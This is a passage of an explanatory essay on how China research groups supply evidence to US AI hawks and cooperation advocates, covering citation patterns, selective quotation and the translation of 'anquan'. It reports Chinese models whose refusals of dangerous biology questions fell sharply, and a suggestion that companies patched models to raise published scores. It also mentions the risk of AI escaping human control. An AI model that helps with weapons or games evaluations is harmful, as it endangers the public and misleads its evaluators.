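# China research groups as a shared source of evidence in the AI safety debate over China

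## The research groups and the dispute over China

China research groups are think tanks, university projects and newsletters that translate and analyse Chinese AI policy, mostly in English. Most people who argue about AI safety in Washington or San Francisco do not read Chinese, so much of what they believe about Chinese regulators, Chinese AI companies and the Chinese government's view of AI risk comes from a handful of these groups, or from journalists who have interviewed their staff. Readers who want the United States to outcompete China often cite the same specialists as readers who want the two countries to work together on AI safety.

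The disagreement sharpened in 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies came out in favour of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI systems. In September the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set down a piece of reasoning that he often heard in conversations about AI safety:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
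2. America cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. So America cannot slow down.

Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, but step 3 is a prediction about a foreign government and foreign companies, and most people who make it cannot check it. Thompson writes that people around the AI industry kept telling him "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended an American strategy that rests on a view of China. Politicians rely on the same prediction. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report. Qi (2026) relayed the report in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

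Step 3 is also ambiguous. It could mean that Chinese companies will not slow down while American ones race ahead, which is easy to believe. It could also mean that they would carry on even if the Americans slowed first, that Beijing would refuse a joint agreement, or that it would sign one and break it. The argument works only if one of these stronger readings is true, because step 2 allows for both countries slowing together. Evidence that Chinese companies are building quickly today supports only the first reading.

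Language is part of the obstacle to checking. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster, who edits the translation project DigiChina, said that people in Washington usually call Chinese technology policy all a secret, when much of it is public for anyone who reads Chinese. He grants that the political system is often opaque. Translation also cannot settle what China's leader, Xi Jinping, would agree to in a negotiation. Thompson dealt with the difficulty of checking by calling and emailing a dozen experts over two weeks.

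### Hawks and cooperation advocates

Hawks in the AI safety debate put keeping a lead over China, and denying it advanced chips and models, before any agreement with it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated this position in an essay about two scenarios for 2028. It argued that democracies must lead in AI, that they already have far more computing power than China, and that they should avoid squandering that advantage. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

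Cooperation advocates think the United States and China can and should reduce AI risks together, and many see talk of a race as part of the danger. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear of losing the race back to a 2017 development plan from China's State Council, roughly its cabinet, and argues that the race story now distorts AI policy debates in both countries.

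Hawks can fear losing control of an AI system as much as cooperation advocates do, so how dangerous someone thinks AI is does not decide their camp. Some people hold parts of both positions, and the best known is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow the rate at which its models improve. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. As Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) point out in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, he also used the essay to call for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on "distillation", the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the aim as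 coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because Amodei thinks America's lead over China limits how far America can slow down. A longer lead therefore gives it more time for safety work. In Thompson's terms, that amounts to rejecting step 2 as written, since America could slow down somewhat without China doing the same, up to the size of its lead. Amodei had already told ChinaTalk in 2025 that fear of a race and support for export controls "aren't really opposed". Chinese state media see no contradiction either, but for a less friendly reason. The experts Qi interviewed said that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China.

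### The groups

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer direct the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Its staff work from Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page. Sheehan writes in *About Matt* that he lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and works in Mandarin. Singer specialises in the governance of the most advanced AI and convenes Track 2 dialogues, unofficial meetings where experts from two countries discuss what their governments dispute. Carnegie typically publishes long interpretive papers. In *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, for instance, Singer and Sheehan (2025) divide Chinese policy since 2017 into four eras and argue that Beijing loosens control over AI companies when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong.

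DigiChina began informally, among specialists at universities, think tanks and consultancies who wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to people without the training to read them. It has published since 2017 and is now based at Stanford University. It typically publishes English translations of laws, draft regulations and speeches, often with commentary. When Webster was interviewed, before the 2020 US election, more than 40 people had contributed and the project had published more than 80 translations and analyses. Webster hoped that researchers would use this work "regardless of their approaches or ideologies", and people in both camps use it.

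MERICS, the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, is the main European group. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator set it up in 2013 because Germany traded heavily with China but had little research on the contemporary country, according to the foundation's *Explaining China*. MERICS has about 20 experts, according to its *Opportunities*. They come from several disciplines and write with the consequences for Europe in mind. On AI, MERICS usually publishes reports or short comments, such as a February 2025 piece by Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi, included in its *Digital China* listing, on American efforts to block China's AI progress and the fallout for other countries. China sanctioned the institute in 2021.

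Georgetown University founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019. CSET is closer to the American security establishment than the other groups are, and it relies heavily on large datasets. By its third year it held records of about 240 million scholarly documents. It also employs professional translators to get past what it calls the "soft encryption" of foreign-language material, and both analysts and outsiders can request a translation. In three years CSET produced 357 translations from Chinese and Russian, but because of copyright it could post only 118 of them on its public website. One set covered a series of Chinese articles on 35 "stranglehold" technologies that China could not make domestically.

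Some of these products are easier for outsiders to check than others. A reader who doubts a DigiChina translation can ask any Chinese speaker to compare it with the original, but has little way to verify a Carnegie author's account of a private conversation in Beijing.

The smaller groups include the China Media Project, which studies the language of Chinese party and state media and tends to be sceptical of optimistic readings. The research groups disagree among themselves. When Singer wrote of "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading AI developers in both countries, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) replied that the party's political goals severely constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, writes the newsletter ChinAI,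 which consists largely of translated Chinese writing about AI. ChinaTalk, which Jordan Schneider founded and edits, runs interviews and essays. The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis publishes first-hand reporting, such as *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which drew on visits to that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

Concordia AI calls for more care. It is a social enterprise in Beijing that works for international cooperation on AI safety, which makes it a source of evidence and also a participant in the dispute. As a source it is hard to do without. Its newsletter came out roughly every two weeks in the autumn of 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* archive shows regular coverage of new rules, new standards and the safety practices of Chinese companies, along with an annual survey of the field and the results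 of the organisation's own model tests. As a participant, it takes part in Track 2 dialogues and United Nations work, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng* profile, which describes one of its managers. Its founder, Brian Tse, wrote an article for Time magazine, excerpted in Concordia AI's *Op-Ed*, that attacks the "China doesn't care about AI safety" argument head-on. Anyone who reads Chinese can compare Concordia's summaries with the public documents behind them. Its judgements about how seriously China takes safety come from an organisation with a stake in the answer, and one that has to operate under the Chinese authorities. (Singer convenes dialogues as well, so Carnegie is not a pure bystander.)

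### Who makes Chinese AI policy

"China" in step 3 refers to many bodies, and it matters which of them is speaking. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) is the most useful guide to them. It works backwards from finished regulations, breaking each into its terms, concepts and requirements, then looking for the earlier speeches, articles and drafts where each appeared. Sheehan describes the process that produces regulations as a funnel with four layers: events in the world, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the party, a public debate among scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies, and the party and state bureaucracies that write the text. Ideas move back and forth between the layers.

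The party leadership sets the direction and can veto anything. In 2023, Sheehan found no sign that Xi had also decided the details of the early AI rules, though many foreigners assume he decides such details. State media did not credit Xi with directing the rules, and they lacked the uncompromising style of policies he had managed personally. The leadership has since paid AI more public attention, and Xi attended the Shanghai conference for the first time in July 2026, so the finding may be out of date.

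The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has written most of the rules. It raises an issue with the party's Central Committee, drafts the regulation with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, and then has those ministries co-sign it so that they will help enforce it. The CAC's original job is controlling online content, and Sheehan doubted in 2023 that it could keep the lead once regulation moved on to subjects such as self-driving cars or frontier AI research. Other agencies can gain influence. The science ministry ran AI policy after 2017 but then fell behind the CAC. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second of seven signatories to the 2023 rules on generative AI, and Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a rough measure of influence.

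The technical bodies sit below the regulators. TC260, a committee in the national standards system, turns broad rules into specifications companies can follow. It has also begun to publish on newer dangers, including a 90-page study of AI agents that Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, studies policy, tests models and lends experts to the CAC. The personnel overlap a good deal. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a working group that first met in March 2026, and that its vice-chairs include people from CAICT and a police ministry research institute.

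Companies and scholars have more influence than outsiders tend to expect, within limits. Tencent, the internet company, popularised "deep synthesis" as a bland replacement for "deepfakes", and the phrase ended up in the title of a national regulation. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules that would have required chatbot makers to guarantee true and accurate output, which nobody knew how to do. Scholars held roundtables and published objections, the search company Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version three months later was much softer. Companies and scholars had some room to influence AI regulation in 2023 because it was new and technical, but none of them would openly contradict Xi, and they would have almost no room on a subject such as Taiwan.

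### Taking a claim apart

A claim about Chinese AI policy has usually passed through several people before it appears in an American argument. It helps to separate what someone observed, what an analyst inferred from it, and what a hawk or a cooperation advocate then added. Good analysts show where their own inferences begin. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that fear of unemployment has spread from ordinary people through the policy community to "(as best as we can tell) high-level CCP officials". The documents and state media coverage can be read directly, but Sheehan is inferring what the officials think.

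Three public statements illustrate the Chinese response to Amodei's September essay. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times called it a "Cold War script". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount".

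Sheehan and Zhuang infer that the official anger had more to do with how Amodei wrote about the Communist Party than with pacing itself. They also judge that the wider Chinese technical and policy community is sceptical of a slowdown but has not rejected it. They base the second judgement partly on Chinese media coverage, which others can look up, and partly on conversations in which influential but unnamed people expressed growing concern about frontier risks and some interest in pacing.

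Hawks may add that Beijing will race whatever America does, so America should keep its chips, while advocates of cooperation may see room for a deal in the scepticism. The spokesperson said neither, and Gao's remark about development does not show what China would do if the United States offered to slow down first.

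## What hawks and cooperation advocates cite

Hawks and cooperation advocates cite the same China research groups, though usually for different purposes. A long hawkish report from 2026 cites them for facts about Chinese laws, companies and models. Several shorter pieces by cooperation advocates mostly use the groups' advice on how to run talks with China, though some don't cite the groups at all. The sample is small, lopsided and chosen by hand, so it can't establish how either camp usually uses these sources.

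### The argument and endnotes of "Red Lines"

The hawkish report, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, with funding from Coefficient Giving. Remler argues that officials in Washington should stop asking how far behind China is in AI and ask what Chinese models can already do. A model that can run a cyberattack on its own, he argues, endangers Americans whether or not an American model does it better. He thinks that ranking the two countries makes policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

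Remler sorts the dangers into three domains: "kinetic" (military, cyber and biological uses), "cognitive" (censorship, surveillance, propaganda and spying) and "economic-technological" (industrial strength and foreign dependence on Chinese products). In each domain, the Communist Party can use the models directly, or the models can spread abroad as cheap or free software with weak safeguards and political bias. He applies this scheme to seven developers. The body of the report includes ByteDance among the seven, but the executive summary lists Baidu instead. He attributes the most serious risks to party rule rather than to AI itself, and largely leaves loss of control, the danger that most worries many cooperation advocates, to other researchers.

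Most of his six recommendations are ways of learning more about Chinese AI:

- The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.
- The federal cybersecurity agency would issue alerts about Chinese models and set up a centre where AI companies share intelligence on threats.
- American companies that host Chinese models would get guidelines for testing their security.
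- The national laboratories would run classified tests of what the models can do in an attacker's hands.
- The State Department would meet a small group of allies every month to share information and agree on joint action.
- The Commerce Department would report twice a year on the state of China's AI industry.

None of the six involves talking to Beijing. Remler also wants tighter export controls and investment restrictions, but he argues that the government cannot aim them well until it understands Chinese AI better.

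For now he gets much of that understanding from the China research groups. At least one of them appears in 46 of his 200 endnotes. The table compares his use of them with that of a memo favouring cooperation, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

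| Group | Endnotes in Remler (of 200) | Notes in MIRI (of 17) | What Remler mainly uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 11 | 0 | Military purchasing, translated speeches and standards |
| ChinaTalk | 11 | 0 | Chinese AI companies and the state's registry of AI products |
| Concordia AI | 7 | 1 | Cyber and biology test scores |
| China Media Project | 6 | 0 | Censorship and political bias in models |
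| DigiChina | 5 | 1 | Texts of laws and plans |
| ChinAI | 4 | 0 | Company strategy, computing power, CAICT's tests |
| Carnegie | 3 | 1 | Surveillance exports, the AI safety framework, robots |
| MERICS | 0 | 0 | Not cited |

The China Media Project's count of six includes two items from its newsletter, Lingua Sinica. The Carnegie row leaves out two endnotes in which Remler cites Sheehan's personal newsletter. Endnote counts are a poor measure of how much Remler relies on a source, since one note may support a passing remark and another a page of argument. Remler relies heavily on CSET's dataset of Chinese military contracts, for instance, to show that the armed forces are adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that 70 percent of the suppliers winning AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024 were non-traditional vendors that did not report state ownership.

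### Where the biology scores came from

Concordia AI is the least expected supplier, because it is a Beijing organisation that works for cooperation and yet produced the evidence for one of the harshest passages in Remler's hawkish report. In that passage, on biological weapons, Remler reports that some newer Chinese models almost stopped refusing dangerous questions, with one ByteDance series falling from 96 percent refusals to 7 percent. Endnote 98 credits these figures to the "Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform" without saying who runs it. *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a visit by the host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, identifies the platform as Concordia's. Remler does name Concordia in the caption to his charts of cyber scores. In *Chinese AI*, an interview with the same podcast, Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, discusses shared red lines and emergency protocols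 for the two countries. The refusal figures count in favour of Concordia's test data, because an organisation that wanted only to make Chinese developers look good would be unlikely to publish them.

Remler acknowledges that several models released in late 2025 refuse harmful biology questions at high rates. He attributes this recovery to companies patching their models to improve published scores, which is possible, but he offers no separate evidence about their motives. He later writes that Chinese developers "have done nothing to address" biological risks, which doesn't fit the recovery he describes. His statement that no Chinese technical papers mention testing for biological risks is also broader than its endnote, which cites documents on two models, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

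A comparison from the same platform is missing. According to The Cognitive Revolution, most of the safety gap between American and Chinese models disappears when two American companies, evidently OpenAI and Anthropic, are excluded. Remler compares refusals of harmful cyber requests using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the American models. Readers could easily attribute the difference to country, though much of it is between these two companies and all other developers.

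Remler says CAICT publishes "cursory, anonymized results" of its model tests, but his endnote cites issue 351 of the ChinAI newsletter rather than anything by CAICT.

### What cooperation advocates cite

MIRI mostly cites sources other than the research groups. Three of its 17 notes cite the groups: DigiChina for a 2017 government plan, Concordia for an interview with the scientist Yi Zeng, and Carnegie for the names of the people who lead China's new AI safety institute. The other 14 cite Chinese and British government documents, speeches, open letters, press reports and similar material. On its web page MIRI also cites TC260's latest AI safety framework directly. MIRI's collection consists of encouraging quotations, as its title indicates, and doesn't weigh them against discouraging ones. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest,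 2025), the Carnegie paper MIRI cites for the names, is more guarded. MIRI leaves out the paper's warning that Chinese motivation to deal with catastrophic risks may be limited, and that the state probably backed the institute to take part in global discussions.

Proposals from Brookings, another Washington think tank, cite Carnegie's researchers for a different purpose. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) discuss the official AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to after the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi. They cite Singer and a co-author, Christina Knight, for the view that the dialogue should cover a shared understanding of the risks and best practices for reducing them. From Sheehan they take the idea of "parallel" action, in which each country improves its own safety work and tells the other about it,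 without making that work depend on a concession. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported this approach the same month, arguing that identical commitments matter far less than progress in both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the China research groups on how to negotiate or how to make progress without negotiating, but not for any fact about Chinese AI policy.

Two months earlier, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander had cited Sheehan's observation that China seems to be taking AI risks more seriously.

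*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026), a trip report published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, cites no China research group. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 discussing loss of control with researchers, officials and people from industry, and came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue. They don't name or quote anyone they spoke to, so a sceptical reader cannot check what they heard. Karson Elmgren used to work at CSET and co-wrote the Carnegie paper on the safety institute, an example of how the groups' expertise also spreads through people, which citation counts don't measure.

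Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave cooperation advocates a quotable line in the headline of *Import AI 422* (Clark 2025), which includes the words "China cares about the same safety risks as us". The headline is based on a Shanghai AI Laboratory study of about 20 models, which produced results similar to those of Western labs. The study appears to be the technical report that The Cognitive Revolution lists among Concordia's contributions. If so, Concordia, a China research group, contributed to this evidence too. Clark's summary makes a narrower claim than the headline, comparing what researchers in the two countries look for and find. The research agenda of one laboratory, even a state-backed one, cannot establish what "China" cares about. Clark is also an awkward source for cooperation advocates because Anthropic argues for denying China advanced chips.

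The China Media Project cited Clark's headline as an example of a belief that "deserves caution". It pointed to the regulator's own standards, which put political content first in their list of risks. Those standards are good evidence of what companies must do to launch a chatbot in China but weak evidence of what the Shanghai researchers worry about, so Clark and the China Media Project could both be right about their own evidence. Like the hawks and cooperation advocates, the China Media Project also left out a qualification. It placed Sheehan among those who see Chinese and Western views converging, which was a little unfair because Sheehan (2024), *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, already warned in its subtitle that Beijing's safety concerns "remain tied up in geopolitical competition".

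Of the texts that lean towards cooperation, Transformer's article on the AI race relies most on the groups for facts. In interviews for the article, Sheehan, Webster and Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng argue that Beijing sees AI chiefly as a tool for economic and social goals. It also lists CSET among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China, and traces key work on the 2022 chip controls to people who had worked there at the same time. A writer who favours cooperation can therefore cite some China research groups as evidence against the race story and describe another as having helped create it.

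### One paragraph from 2017

Both camps cite the State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in the same English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Remler cites it in endnote 29 and MIRI in note 1.

Remler cites the plan as evidence that China mixes civilian and military AI, describing it as "explicitly mandating two-way transfer between military and civilian AI research". MIRI opens the memo with the plan, citing it as the earliest evidence that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage on global AI governance".

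Both can find support in a single short paragraph of the plan, a basic principle headed "Open-Source and Open". In DigiChina's translation, one sentence tells officials to "promote two-way conversion and application for military and civilian scientific and technological achievements". The sentence after it reads, in part, "Actively participate in global research and development and management of AI". (MIRI doesn't say which passage it has in mind, but this one fits.)

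Remler leaves out the second sentence and an earlier passage in which the State Council asks for attention to safety risks and for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". MIRI leaves out the sentence on civil-military integration, along with the plan's stated aims of gaining a first-mover advantage, strengthening national defence and making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030.

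Both readings also make the text sound firmer than it is. "Promote" is weaker than "explicitly mandating", and the translators introduce the plan as an "aspirational document". MIRI's reading goes further beyond the text, because a government that wants to take part in managing AI worldwide has not said that it would accept limits on its own AI. The rest of the sentence MIRI cites is about making good use of the world's innovative resources, which sounds more like industrial policy than arms control. CSET's procurement data provides later evidence for Remler's reading.

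The full paragraph shows that in 2017 the Chinese government wanted civilian AI to help its armed forces and also wanted a say in how the world manages AI. The two aims don't conflict. The United States also uses commercial AI for war, and Remler himself mentions reports that Anthropic's Claude models helped the American military choose targets in Iran in 2026.

The two camps also disagree about official texts that they read without a translator. Remler and MIRI both cite China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and its 2025 Action Plan, from the foreign ministry's English website. MIRI quotes the Initiative's support for an international institution to govern AI within the United Nations framework. Remler reads the two documents as making state sovereignty the organising principle of AI governance. He thinks Beijing prefers the United Nations because it can build coalitions of developing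 countries there and keep non-governmental organisations out.

### A Carnegie article with the middle removed

Remler's use of *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) is a clearer case of selective quotation. The article is about the second version of TC260's AI safety framework, and its subtitle refers to "growing concern" over the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Remler cites it, along with the framework itself, for two of the framework's listed risks, "challenges to existing social order" and "supply chain safety", and concludes that Chinese AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense". He leaves out the material on weapons and loss of control, which is the part a Western safety researcher would recognise at once.

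The phrase about social order is also less sinister in context. Sheehan and Singer quote very similar words from the framework's first version, where they end a sentence about changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education. Someone who reads the phrase in Remler's report will probably think of protest and censorship instead.

Remler could have drawn real support from the article. Sheehan and Singer say that controlling political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and will probably remain so. They also say that the framework isn't binding and that Beijing "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk". MacCarthy and Schonander's May article also omits these reservations and cites Sheehan only as evidence that China is growing more serious, though they may have been thinking of something he wrote later about newer guidance. Even so,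 someone who read only their article would not learn that China's binding rules have mostly served to control political content. Remler's account, read alone, gives the impression that the framework had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

### Disagreements about facts and about policy

Hawks and cooperation advocates both think that Chinese open-weight models have weak safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander call them riskier than American ones and cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help with bioweapons. Remler cites what looks like the same evaluation for its cyber scores. Remler wants faster testing and coordination with allies, while MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese experts to compare ways of testing models for such dangers. The evaluation doesn't support one plan over the other, and a government could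 do both.

The two sides also agree on the facts about American companies' use of Chinese models. Two Republican House committee chairs have been investigating this use since April 2026, when they wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). In a July letter to DoorDash, they acknowledge that such models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise, but they treat the models' popularity as a security problem (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander accept that China releases open models to embed them in the world's technology, but advise against using safety talks to make it stop, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry.

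Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, is an example of how loosely views on chip controls and views on talks with China are connected. Remler cites him on the damage that export controls have done to Chinese AI. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him because he wants those controls tightened but says this would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". His plan for cooperation is more ambitious than theirs, and they think it asks too much of the talks. He wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI and, to a lesser extent, American AI, while they want an exchange of technical advice with no bargaining.

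The two sides also disagree about facts, most importantly about China's motives. Remler says that people who want to work with Beijing on shared risks are "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power. MIRI takes official statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. Sheehan, whom both sides cite, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that there had been "a pretty big evolution" in China's domestic discussion of AI safety, but that claim does not extend to what the leadership would sign.

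The sincerity of China's leaders matters more for some kinds of cooperation than for others. A joint halt of the sort MIRI wants would fail if they were insincere and nobody could verify what they were doing, so encouraging speeches lend MIRI's proposal little support. Parallel safety work depends much less on sincerity. If American experts explain how they test a model for dangerous biology knowledge, and Chinese developers adopt the test only to protect the party's reputation, the result is still that fewer people can get help with a weapon.

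## Translations and the word that means both safety and security

Hawks and cooperation advocates who quote Chinese documents in English rely on several decisions by translators that they don't see. These decisions matter a lot because other ways of learning about Chinese politics have closed. Tanner Greer, who directs the Center for Strategic Translation, told City Journal that outsiders cannot get into most archives in Xi's China and that officials no longer grant interviews.

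### Making a policy translation

The choice of what to translate matters because even an accurate translation of an alarming article can mislead readers if nobody translates the duller replies to it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs a translation library called Interpret: China. It chooses texts based on who wrote and published them, how widely others cite them, and whether they give the official line or a new argument that might influence policy. CSET translates documents free of charge at the request of the US government, universities and nonprofits, so American demand partly determines which Chinese documents are available in English.

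The translator then has to find out who issued the text and whether it is a draft, a final rule or one professor's opinion. CSET puts this information on a cover sheet, along with the Chinese title and links to the original and an archived copy.

CSET's translation manager, Ben Murphy, spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy* profile. He edits the work of outside translators and keeps a public glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese terms, of which he is the "final arbiter", in the words of ETO, CSET's data platform. Having one arbiter keeps terms consistent across hundreds of documents, but it also spreads any debatable choice through all of them. The remedy is footnotes that mark where another translator might have chosen differently.

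### Anquan in four versions of one standard

The everyday Chinese word anquan (安全) is hard to translate in AI policy because it covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidents, and security, meaning protection from attack or political threat. Chinese speakers use it for food safety and for national security, and usually rely on context to tell the two meanings apart.

CSET has translated four successive versions of China's standard for generative AI services, which companies use to assess a chatbot before they file it with the CAC. The first was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The Chinese authors' own English title began "Basic security requirements", but CSET used "safety" instead. The translator's note explains that "the authors are mainly discussing the prevention of accidents or unforeseen problems", which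 is safety, rather than "deliberate abuse or sabotage", which is security.

The same note appears in the three later versions. The first of these was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a draft national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), and a final one, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

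| Version | Chinese text published | CSET translation | Chapter on training data | What CSET's summary stresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee draft | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | "Corpus Safety" | Internationally recognised risks and censorship together |
| Technical document | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | "Corpus Safety" | The same, plus supply-chain checks |
| Draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | "Training Data Security" | Content the party dislikes |
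| Final national standard | 30 June 2025 | 28 May 2026 | "Training Data Safety" | Good practice with data, and doubts about enforcement |

"Safety" is a defensible translation, but it doesn't fit everything in the standard. When a chatbot criticises the Communist Party, its maker usually didn't intend it to, so this is a safety problem by the translator's definition. The officials who want to prevent it, however, are thinking of political security, and no single English word covers both meanings.

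CSET has also translated anquan inconsistently. In its translation of the May 2024 draft, the chapter on training data "Security" contains sections called "Data Source Safety", "Data Content Security" and "Data Annotation Safety". The Chinese uses anquan in all of them, so an English reader could infer a distinction that the original doesn't make.

One switch does follow CSET's rule. In the February 2024 document, TC260 tells companies to watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. CSET calls these "security risks" because they involve deliberate abuse. But many English-speaking researchers would count help with biological weapons as an AI safety issue, so the English words don't clearly separate the two kinds of risk either.

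CSET's summaries probably influence more people than its footnotes do. The first two give similar weight to risks such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data and to guidelines on answering questions about Chinese politics and history. In the third, CSET wrote that the standard "primarily focuses" on stopping content the party finds objectionable. Its examples range from pornography, bullying and copyright infringement, which most governments also object to, to criticism of the party's monopoly on power. CSET (2025) repeated this emphasis in an overview of the standards that December, but five months later its summary of the final version left out censorship.

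The final version of the standard still covers the subject. It keeps an appendix of 31 risks and, according to its introduction, mainly targets services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society. CSET was comparing the final text with the earlier draft, and probably described only what was new. Still, a hawk citing the December 2024 summary and a cooperation advocate citing the May 2026 one would both be quoting CSET correctly.

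### One clause, translated twice

Xi's speech at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 contains a shorter example. One of the questions he said humanity must answer, about algorithms that take part in decisions, was 安全如何保障 (literally "anquan how guarantee"). The official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), translates this as "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" The newsletter Sinocism had Anthropic's Claude translate the speech and then edited the result. That version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), has "how is safety to be guaranteed?"

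An American who reads "security" will probably think of hackers, spies or the party's hold on power, and may conclude that Xi's concern has little in common with Western worries about AI. "Safety" suggests algorithms making harmful decisions, which sounds like a basis for talks. Xi didn't say whose anquan he meant, or what threatens it. The neighbouring questions, about living with thinking machines and about ethics, make "safety" a slightly more likely reading. But in a later paragraph he uses the word for both AI that stays under human control and national security.

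The official English translation is a poor basis for choosing between readings. Elsewhere in the speech, it reads "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", but in the Chinese, Xi says that China gives equal weight to development and anquan. The translators rendered anquan as two words and left out the equal weight, so the English sounds more cautious about AI than the original.

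The phrase 安全、可靠、可控 was also translated as "safe, secure and controllable", although Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) had used "safe, reliable and controllable" a year earlier. A reader comparing only the English versions might wrongly conclude that Xi had added security to his list.

Such slips also occur outside AI. China Focus' *What's Lost in Translation?* describes a comparison that found critical differences between passages from 91 Chinese foreign-policy texts and their official English versions. Remler and MIRI both relied on official English versions like these.

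Chinese engineers have trouble with anquan too. In May 2026, Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University proposed in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same") to keep anquan for safety and use anbao (安保), a word familiar from embassy protection, for security. In a simple version of the distinction, safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security means protecting the system from threats in those surroundings.

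Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose maker argues that it has dealt with every hazard it identified. An attacker could still get past the check on software updates and change how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call everything an anquan problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and not ask for evidence about attackers.

Zhao concedes that the old usage is fixed in laws, standards and textbooks, and would not change those names. Zhao would have new papers and engineering documents use both terms until the distinction caught on or died out. Even if the distinction catches on, it won't help much with party speeches, whose writers may find a word with both meanings useful.

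### Drafts, standards and laws

A translator can get every word right and the reader can still misjudge what kind of document it is. Chinese documents on AI fall into a rough order of legal rank:

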